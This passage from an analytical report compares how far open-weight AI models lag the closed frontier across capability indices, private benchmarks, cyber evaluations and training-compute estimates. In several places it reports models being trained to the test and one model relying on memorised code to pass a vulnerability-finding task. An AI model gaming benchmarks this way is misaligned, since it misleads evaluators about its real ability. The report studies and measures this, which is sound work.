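The eight-month estimate comes instead from comparing V4 Pro with GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and performed about as well. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the American frontier rose 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The statistical error on V4 Pro's score, 28 points either way, equals only about half a month of progress at that rate, so sampling error can't explain why the same model's lag is much shorter on other indices.

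The choice of tests can change the measured gap. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On six of CAISI's nine benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and one test of software engineering, V4 Pro was at most 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5. It was 33 to 39 points behind on the other three: ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning; PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language; and a set of hacking challenges.

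CAISI weights the five domains equally, as it does the benchmarks within each domain. V4 Pro did badly on ARC-AGI-2, the hacking challenges and PortBench. The first two each make up a whole domain and PortBench makes up half of one, so the three together carry half the total weight. CAISI also inferred V4 Pro's score on the hacking challenges from a subset of the tasks.

CAISI committed to the suite in advance, so it did not pick tests because V4 Pro had failed them. That is an advantage over reports by developers, who can choose which of their own results to show. However, abstract puzzles and hacking challenges may not deserve two fifths of the weight in a measure of general capability, and the gap is much smaller on scientific questions.

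Epoch AI estimates V4 Pro's training compute at $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about a seventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, eight months of progress cut the compute needed for a given capability roughly in half. The remaining factor of about three could come from DeepSeek's own efficiency edge or from error in the GPT-5 estimate.

CAISI's charts also include a trend line for each country. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* read the one in the V4 Pro evaluation as showing a widening gap. CAISI's text makes a weaker claim, that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months", which would fit two parallel lines. If the lines do diverge, the lag grows too. Suppose the American line rises by $u$ points a year and the Chinese line by $c$. The lag then changes by

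$$1 - \frac{c}{u}$$

years each year, so a Chinese line that rises 20% more slowly would add about 2.4 months to the lag every year.

The apparent trend depends on where the fitted lines begin. For a similar chart in July, CAISI fitted the lines to record-setting models from o1 onwards. DeepSeek-R1 followed o1 by about a month, so the lines start when the gap was unusually small, and almost any later gap will make them appear to diverge.

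The Decoder objected that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had stayed roughly constant. The first objection can't be ruled out directly, but CAISI took steps that limit the room for bias. It ran the models with the same tools and token budgets, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, a result that does not favor American companies. On the second objection, Epoch AI, which is not a government body, has a strict estimate of six months, closer to CAISI's figure than to the lags on the Artificial Analysis index.

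CAISI's next overall result was a shorter lag of six months. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which came out on June 16, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

Open models had not necessarily gained two months on the frontier, even though the measured gap fell from eight months to six. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro score within about two percentage points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks for which CAISI lists both. On the eighth, the hacking challenges, GLM-5.2 leads by 39% to 32%. The July assessment also left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest domains, so some of the narrowing may come from the change in tests.

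CAISI's other results don't extend the series. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 didn't give a lag in months, though it found that the model trailed GPT-5 on software engineering and matched it on some mathematics. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber skills.

### Lags on the Artificial Analysis index

The Intelligence Index combines a model's results on a set of benchmarks into a score between 0 and 100. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used it to compute the backward-looking lag on release day for each of the 23 open models that had set a new open record by June 17, 2026. The lag peaked at 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, fell to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2.

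These figures measure the lag on the days open models are released, when it is shortest. Epoch AI's average also includes the days between releases. With 23 records since 2023, or roughly one every two months, averaging over all days would add about a month to the lags from the Artificial Analysis index.

The high starting point is also doubtful. DeepSeek-V3 scored 132.3 in the October edition of the ECI, and the first closed model to score higher was o1-mini, which was only three and a half months older. On the Artificial Analysis index, its closed equivalent was Claude 3 Opus, which was almost ten months older. yaroslavvb warns that this index relies on today's hard tests, on which models from 2023 all score low, so their order is noisy. The same problem may affect some models from 2024. The gap narrows much less on the ECI.

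*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 lags American models on both indices. Each estimate is a range, bounded by the ages of the American models that score just below and just above K3. The lag is 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI, where K3's score of 155.5 is the blogger's own preliminary estimate. Both lags are measured to Moonshot's announcement of K3 on July 16. Measuring to the release of the weights on July 27 adds about eleven days.

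The same pattern holds for every 2026 model in this comparison:

| Open model | Artificial Analysis index | Another index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 9.8 months | 3.5 months (ECI) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 months | about 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 months | about 6 months (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months (ECI, preliminary) |

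scaling01 offers two reasons. Tests of AI agents and short programming tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese developers are strong in both. The index also ignores how difficult each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones, whereas the ECI estimates both from the data. The blogger calls the Artificial Analysis index a measure of "everyday usefulness", which seems fair. A company choosing a coding assistant may care more about that than about general capability.

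The direction of the trend also differs between the two indices. In the trend lines scaling01 fitted to each country's record-setting models, the Chinese line overtakes the American one in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never does on the ECI. The ECI lines put the current lag at 6.1 months. They also project that Chinese models will match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, in March 2027, a lag of eleven months. That forecast is rough because the Mythos score was converted from Anthropic's in-house version of the index.

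### The forecast for December 3, 2026

The gap on the Artificial Analysis index has narrowed, and *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) playfully forecasts the exact date it will close. The forecast comes from drawing a straight line through the lags since summer 2024 and extending it to zero.

No open model was close to the frontier as the date approached. In late November, the best open model on the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In June, GLM-5.2 had 51 and Claude Fable 5 had 60, a gap of 9 points. Some of the increase may be due to a change in Artificial Analysis's method between the two dates, since Chinese models did somewhat worse on the tests it added. But the forecast would still be wrong unless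 that change accounted for all 18 points.

Dborin had already repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months throughout the period. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most other tests it had grown moderately. The gap on the combined index narrowed largely because open developers caught up in coding, and they could not keep gaining at that rate once only a month or two remained.

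Under the formula from the previous section, with a compute ratio of 10 and the same round growth rates, a lag of 3.4 months implies that open developers are about 4.6 times as efficient as the leader. A lag of zero requires them to be 10 times as efficient, enough to offset the whole compute ratio. For the forecast to come true, they would have had to more than double their efficiency advantage in under six months or train with far more compute.

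The projected date also depends on the shape of the curve. Dborin's straight line reached zero in December 2026, while scaling01's S-shaped curves, fitted to the same index about a month later, crossed about a year after that date.

Other recent figures are harder to use. Mozilla put Chinese open models four months behind in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The November article from Tom's Hardware gave Mozilla's range as three to six months and suggested the lag could reach nine, but that forecast depends on tighter chip controls and better defences against copying. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged K3 to be at least four months behind and probably six, which agrees with the ECI but is a personal assessment.

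### Which estimates can be compared

| Estimate | Date | Method | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 12 months (Epoch AI) | November 2024 | Matches with earlier closed models, before the ECI | None given |
| 3.5 months, 7 points (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | ECI, average over score levels since 2023, generous match | Varied, at times zero |
| 4 months, 8 points (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | ECI, average over days since January, 5% rule | Slightly wider than in October |
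| 6 months (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | Same days, higher score required | No earlier figure |
| About 8 months, V4 Pro (CAISI) | May 2026 | Item response theory, five domains | Widening, as The Decoder read the chart |
| About 6 months, GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | July 2026 | Item response theory, no abstract reasoning | Shorter than in May |
| 3.4 months, GLM-5.2 (yaroslavvb) | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, release day | Narrowing since December 2024 |
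| Just under 5 months (Dborin) | Mid-2026 | Average over 18 Artificial Analysis benchmarks | Flat |
| 1.2 to 1.6 months, Kimi K3 (scaling01) | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, US against China | Narrowing |
| 4.4 to 5.3 months, Kimi K3 (scaling01) | July 2026 | Preliminary ECI, US against China | No catch-up |

The two Kimi K3 rows use the same model, day and matching rule, so the index alone explains the difference of three to four months between their estimates. Epoch AI's two rows for May 2026 differ only in the matching rule, which accounts for a two-month difference. The two GLM-5.2 rows are also comparable, since both start from the model's release and use the closest equivalent among closed models.

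Comparisons over time are much weaker. Epoch AI changed its averaging method and revised its scores between October and May, and CAISI changed its domains between May and July, so neither pair of rows can establish a trend. Only yaroslavvb and Dborin apply one method across the whole period since 2024. Both use data from Artificial Analysis, but their results differ. The lag narrows on the combined index, which gives most of its weight to coding and agent tasks, and stays flat when all 18 benchmarks are weighted equally.

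## The trend on private tests, on new kinds of task and on cyber tasks

Much of the disagreement between the combined indices comes from their choice of tests. That choice matters even more if developers train their models for particular benchmarks, because a model can then score higher than its general ability warrants. Private benchmarks help check for this because developers can't see the questions, and tests of new kinds of task help because developers have had little time to prepare for them.

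### Private and public benchmarks

A May 2026 study measured the lag separately on eight private and nine public benchmarks. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind the closed frontier on the public benchmarks, similar to the four-month average that Epoch AI reported that spring, and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. In both groups, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

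For each benchmark, the researchers set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. Each data point is the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it, dated to the open model's release. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of its o1 reasoning model, on September 12, 2024, and it crossed several thresholds on various benchmarks. R1 crossed some of the same thresholds on January 20, 2025, which was 130 days, or about 4.3 months, later. The study counts each pair of models only once per benchmark, so each benchmark where this happened contributes one data point of 4.3 months. There are about 110 data points in all.

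The thresholds that R1 missed in January 2025 enter the data only when a later open model crosses them, so their gaps are longer. After closed models jump ahead, the measured gap therefore starts short, as open models cross the easy thresholds, and grows as they cross the harder ones, even if open developers improve at a steady pace. This probably exaggerates the dip at R1 and some of the rise just after it. It explains less well why the rise lasted until May 2026, because closed models made new jumps in the meantime and each jump restarts the pattern.

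A single data point in the study can also overstate how far a model lags behind the frontier. One records a gap of ten months for Kimi K2.5 on ARC-AGI-2, although the model was less than ten months behind. It was the first open model to cross a low threshold that closed models had crossed ten months earlier, but it also crossed higher thresholds that closed models had reached more recently. The study's figures are therefore more comparable to Epoch AI's averages over time than to the release-day lags on the Artificial Analysis index.

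Several biases could inflate the study's estimate of the gap. One is the winner's curse, in which the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run. If ten closed models and three open ones all have a true ability one standard error below a threshold, each has about a 16% chance of crossing it by luck. The chance that at least one crosses is about 82% for the closed models and about 40% for the open ones. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so the first closed model tends to cross earlier than its true ability warrants, which lengthens the measured gap.

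Hosting can also affect the measured gap. People who run private benchmarks don't want their questions to leak, so they often run Chinese open models through outside companies that promise to keep no data. Faults in those companies' software can subtly lower a model's scores. Some "private" benchmarks have also been exposed to closed developers, which favours closed models. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the ARC-AGI questions have passed through closed developers' services.

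The researchers also had to use judgement where data was missing. No benchmark tests every model, so they rejected a data point if a model the benchmark hadn't tested would probably have crossed the threshold much earlier. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make these decisions and overruled it in several cases, always to put a data point back in. They published the reasons, but another team could decide differently, which could make the measured gap larger or smaller. Many of the scores from 2023 and 2024 also came from the models' developers.

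These problems make the estimated gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests less certain than the direction of the trend. Hosting faults would matter more on private tests than on public ones, yet the gap grew on both. But the winner's curse could affect both groups of tests, and it may have become stronger as closed developers released models more often.

### Training to the test

The study suspects that open developers train to the test more than closed ones do. A developer may leave benchmark questions in its training data, so the model has already seen the answers. It may also build reinforcement learning tasks that closely resemble a benchmark, which raises the score without an equal improvement elsewhere. Private tests keep their questions secret, which prevents memorised answers but not practice on similar tasks. The study therefore speculates that the gap is even larger on real work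 than on private tests, partly because the big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 allow a more controlled comparison, because CAISI ran both a public and a private software engineering test on the same models. It also ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores there, so faulty outside hosting can't explain the results.

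| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |

GPT-5.5's odds of passing a check on its code are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and five times GLM-5.2's on the private one. Training to the public test would produce this pattern. But Claude Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of closed model. GPT-5.5 may also simply be better at rewriting programs in another language, which the private test involves, while SWE-bench Verified involves repairing existing programs.

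Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test. Opus 4.6 was four months old when GLM-5.2 came out, so the lag on this test was at least four months.

Memory can also help with tasks that have no answer key. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had GLM-5.3 look for vulnerabilities in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model relied partly on code reconstructed from memory in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models have presumably memorised a good deal of public code too, but we don't have the same figure for them, so this result casts doubt on GLM-5.3's score more than on the size of the gap.

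### WeirdML and furniture assembly

In WeirdML, one of the study's eight private benchmarks, models write programs to solve unusual machine learning problems and can improve their code over five attempts. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported results on 19 such tasks for models going back to GPT-4. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which they did with Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's R1 was the first capable open reasoning model, but it didn't catch up with the closed ones. R1-0528, its May 2025 update, came closer but still fell short of o1. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, several newer Chinese models had roughly matched DeepSeek's, but none had reached o1's level.

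On the ECI, R1 trailed o1 by only about a month. WeirdML is a single test and presents its conclusions as tentative, but it suggests that R1's strong results on well-known benchmarks overstated how well it handled unfamiliar programming problems.

Epoch AI tested models' visual and spatial reasoning on another unfamiliar task, using 60 photos of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly. Few developers are likely to have trained for this task directly, yet the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by about seven months, which falls between the study's figures for public and private tests.

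### Three eras of catching up

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) drew the opposite conclusion about the trend. They argued that a single set of benchmarks can't measure several years of progress, because each benchmark goes out of date once models master it. They divided the period since 2022 into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, they said, one closed developer makes a breakthrough, others work out how it was done, and open models catch up. For each era, they measured the time from the first leading closed model to the first open model that matched it.

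Each era has its own tests, such as competition mathematics for the reasoning era and long programming tasks and web research for the agent era. On each test, the era's best result counts as 100 and the other models are scored relative to it. A model's composite score is its average across the era's tests. Cloutier and colleagues ran most of the tests themselves, with the software and settings in use when each model came out.

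| Era | First closed model | First open model to match it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528 (May 2025) | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 4.8 months |

The 17 months are counted from the release of GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023. The time open models take to catch up roughly halves from one era to the next. If it halved again, they would match the next breakthrough in about two and a half months.

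Three points are very few for a trend, and the choice of starting models affects all of them. For the early scaling era, Cloutier and colleagues also judged that DeepSeek-V3 had matched GPT-4o, with composite scores of 94.1 and 95.5. That took about seven months, less than the time they give for the reasoning era, so a series that started with GPT-4o would show the time rising and then falling.

The agent era has the same problem. Cloutier and colleagues started it with Claude Opus 4.5 because most experts regard that as the first reliable agent model. GPT-5.2 came out shortly afterwards and did better on their own tests. The first open model to pass GPT-5.2 was GLM-5.2, six months after GPT-5.2 was released. If the era starts with GPT-5.2, the time open models take to catch up falls by about 30% between the second and third eras instead of by almost half.

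Closed developers also release models much more often than before. The average interval between releases was 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Open models took 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 of these intervals, respectively, to match the era's first model. By that rough count, the delay hasn't shrunk. Newer releases may well bring smaller improvements, so the count doesn't replace a measurement in months. But a closed model that open developers match in under five months may be two or three releases old by then.

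Cloutier and colleagues' experience at work also differs from their scores. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their composite, which would mean that open models had caught up completely by July 2026, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They credited Anthropic's better software around the model, but also said that developers can easily raise scores on public benchmarks by training on similar tasks. They had picked newer tests to limit memorisation, but newer tests do little to prevent such training. The ECI, on which Kimi K3 trailed by four to five months, supports their preference more than their composite does.

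### Lags on cyber tasks

Governments and security companies have tested open models closely on hacking, because defenders need to know how long they have before such skills become widely available. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used two kinds of test. It found that open models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

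The short tests were 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. AISI sorted them into four levels of difficulty, from tasks for people with little security experience to tasks for experts with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

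The long tests were cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model for cyber tasks when it was released. V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this range, which is longer than AISI's headline figure for GLM-5.2.

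CAISI used different tasks from AISI's short tests but reached the same result, finding that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks and found that open models lagged closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. It also found that the length of task a model can handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best closed models could handle tasks about twice as long as the best open models could.

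The next two leading open models were Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July on "The Last Ones" and on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns partial credit for reaching milestones. The precise ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

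| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed on "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole range once in ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, had completed it in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Kimi K3 was about three months behind Mythos Preview if a single completion counts as a match, but it hadn't caught up if a match requires similar reliability. The joint test didn't give a lag in months.

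GLM-5.3 reached the top ExploitBench milestone a month later. In Anthropic's tests, it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). That difference is too small to show which model is better. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models with Mythos Preview's abilities now exist outside Anthropic's control. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had argued for restricting such models, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful.

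Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Mythos Preview, and at first gave access only to selected security partners. It reported an even smaller gap on finding flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known vulnerabilities, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Memory could also help most on this kind of test, because the vulnerabilities are already known and the code is public. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored below both models in Z.ai's own results.

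GLM-5.3's lag was longer over a wider set of tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October, GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier's level from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. If that lag is measured up to October, about two months of it passed after the model was announced.

The gap was larger on Irregular's scenarios, which require many dependent steps. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 at least once, the best result of any open model Irregular had tested. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models had completed nine of ten and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations. Those evaluations used different numbers of scenarios, so the results aren't strictly comparable. By Pogorelec's account, closed models began to show comparable progress with GPT-5.2 in December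 2025, which would put GLM-5.3 about eight months behind.

### Why the gap is larger on long tasks

The earlier arithmetic for long tasks, in which one uncorrected error ends the attempt, also applies to a 32-step attack. If a model gets past each step with the same probability $p$, the average number of steps it completes is

$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^{32} = \frac{p\,(1 - p^{32})}{1 - p}.$$

GLM-5.2's average of 11 steps corresponds to a $p$ of about 92%, Kimi K3's 17 to about 96%, and the leading models' 28.5 to about 99.3%. Kimi K3 would therefore score only three or four percentage points below the leading models on a test of single steps, although it completes only about 60% as many steps on the full range.

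Under the same assumption, Kimi K3 would finish the range in about a quarter of its attempts and the best closed models in about four fifths. Kimi K3 actually finished it in one in ten attempts, and the best closed models in six or seven in ten. Both rates are lower than predicted, perhaps because a few steps are much harder than the rest, though ten attempts are too few to be sure.

This arithmetic explains the gap in scores but not the longer lag in months. If only reliability on each step mattered, a model that matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks would also match it on long ones, and both tests would show the same lag. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, but on the range it kept pace only as far as step 11 and then stalled.

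Long attacks must therefore depend on something that the short tasks don't measure well. The model has to keep track of what it has learned about the network, change its plan after a failure and keep working for up to 100 million tokens. Open models may have acquired these skills later than the narrow ones. AISI offers the simpler explanation that GLM-5.2 may have lacked the specific hacking skill for the next step. The results don't show which explanation is right.

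The difference between four and seven months is also uncertain. It comes entirely from whether GLM-5.2 is placed level with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which came out less than three months apart. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer of them.

### Where the results agree and conflict

All three lines of evidence include OpenAI's jump to reasoning models or its aftermath, but they give very different times for open models to catch up. R1 crossed some of o1-preview's thresholds after 4.3 months. On Cloutier and colleagues' composite, R1-0528 closed the gap after 8.5 months. On WeirdML, no open model had reached o1's level after 11 months. These results are compatible because an open model can match part of an advance quickly and take much longer to match the rest.

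Different starting dates explain much of the disagreement about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues' series starts with a catch-up in July 2024, when the lag was long, and has no point for January 2025 because R1 hadn't yet matched o1-preview on their composite. The 17-benchmark study finds its smallest gap in January 2025 and measures growth from there. Both results are consistent with a lag that fell sharply during 2024 and then partly grew back.

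AISI's results show the lag shrinking between 2025 and mid-2026, while the 17-benchmark study shows it growing. Training on published questions probably doesn't explain the shrinking lag, because AISI used its own tasks and ranges. The difference in subject may be a better explanation. Axios reports that Chinese developers have been tuning their models for cyber tasks, and progress there need not carry over to visual puzzles or mathematics.

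Timing also plays a part, because the 17-benchmark study appeared in May 2026, when V4 Pro was the newest leading open model it could have included. V4 Pro lagged by more than seven months on "The Last Ones", which would have fitted AISI's range for 2025. The improvement on that test came with GLM-5.2 in June, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed within two months. Updating the study to include these models would show whether open developers have narrowed the gap in general or mainly in coding and hacking.

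The closed frontier has also advanced since then. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the ECI in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That is about 15 points above the leader in Epoch AI's April figures. None of the catch-up times above reflect this advance, because they all measure how long it took to match earlier models.

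## Whether closed labs' compute lead is growing

Closed developers are buying computing power at a rate that no open developer is known to match. This will widen the capability gap only if the closed leaders' compute grows faster than open developers' compute and more compute keeps improving capability. Open developers must also be unable to make up the difference through efficiency, and the closed leaders must use the extra compute to build better models, not only to serve more users.

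### Budgets and chips

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The comparison uses only these two companies, which had to publish their accounts to go public. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba may well have bigger budgets.

Growth in closed labs' compute is easier to document. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 103,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold rise in two years. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory just under a million and SpaceXAI 615,000. These are median estimates, and the range for DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million.

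Closed labs' spending on compute has kept rising in 2026. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic paid $8.95 billion for computing and related infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost four times the $2.33 billion it paid in the first half of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic can also afford to keep spending, since its compute bill fell from twice its revenue to 55% of revenue over the same period and its share sale could raise up to $100 billion. Drawing on the same filing, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. Spending $800 billion at the rate of early 2026 would take about 45 years, so Anthropic clearly plans to spend much faster.

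Open developers' plans are smaller and less well documented. After launching Kimi K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it was short of compute, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. It then told investors that it planned to list in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report that thezvi relayed. A listing would help pay for compute, but American export controls also restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy.

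The closed leaders' compute budgets are much larger than open developers' and are growing by a factor of three or four a year. No comparable data series exists for open developers, but their budgets are unlikely to be growing as fast.

### The compute ratio in released models

The lag formula uses the compute ratio $R$, which compares the training compute of each side's best model and not the budgets. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute come with confidence labels:

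| Model | Released | Access | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | Likely | 126.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | High-precision | 128 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (updated) | July 2025 | Open | $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ | Likely | 145.8 |
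| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ | Likely | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | Open | $4.4 \times 10^{24}$ | Likely | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | Likely | 148.2 |

Llama's figure comes from an older Epoch AI list that uses different labels. The other figures come from the table Epoch AI published in May 2026.

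Compute figures for closed models are much less reliable than those for open models. Developers of open models usually publish the number of parameters and training tokens, which are enough to calculate training compute. For closed models, Epoch AI has to estimate it from the hardware and training time, from executives' remarks about cost, or from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the unusually efficient DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure. The older list also put GPT-4.5 at $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about a sixth of Epoch AI's later estimate.

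Subject to that warning, $R$ can be calculated for three dates. In July 2024, the best open model was Llama 3.1 405B and the best closed one was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at an estimated $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so $R$ was about 1. For DeepSeek-R1 and o1 in January 2025, $R$ was about 10. For Qwen3 and GPT-5 in August 2025, it was about 14.

Nearly all of the increase came in the first six months. The leading closed model's compute barely changed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but $R$ rose tenfold because the best open model now came from DeepSeek instead of Meta, whose budget was similar to a leading closed lab's. After that, $R$ grew by perhaps 40%, well within the error of the estimates. This fits Epoch AI's reading of its data that the training-compute gap has grown, though not dramatically.

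The compute ratio depends most on which closed model is chosen. Using Grok 4 instead of GPT-5 raises the ratio to Qwen3 from 14 to about 100. But Grok 4 scored only 1.6 points above Qwen3, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably inefficient for its size. GPT-5 is the better comparison because it was the most capable closed model at the time.

### Better models on a ninth of the compute

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 18 points higher than Llama 3.1 405B with a ninth of the training compute. This appears to seriously weaken the claim that compute decides who leads.

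Kimi K2's mixture-of-experts design accounts for almost all of the thirteenfold difference in training compute between it and Llama. Dividing Llama's compute by six times its 405 billion parameters gives about 15.6 trillion tokens, and Moonshot reported 15.5 trillion in *Kimi K2*. The two models therefore processed about the same amount of text, but Llama used all of its parameters for every token, while Kimi K2 used 32 billion of its trillion.

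DeepSeek had shown a few months earlier that this design could work without loss of quality. Its V3 became the best open pre-trained model while using about a tenth of Llama 3's compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch credits V3's mixture-of-experts design, its more compact form of attention (how a model relates each token to earlier ones), and its training to predict several tokens at once.

A threefold yearly gain in efficiency comes to a factor of about 4.5 over the 16 months between Llama 3.1 and V3.2. That is too little to explain the ninefold saving in compute, let alone the extra 18 points. The most likely explanation for the rest is the arrival of reasoning models, since reasoning training raised scores without much additional compute.

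The same shift helped closed developers. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4 with only about three times the training compute. Because open and closed developers both got far more out of their compute than before, differences in training compute explained little of the progress between mid-2024 and the end of 2025. This doesn't refute the claim that more compute increases capability when methods are held fixed. But open models did not fall much further behind when Meta lost the open lead, as extrapolating from compute alone would have led one to expect.

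### The larger open models of 2026

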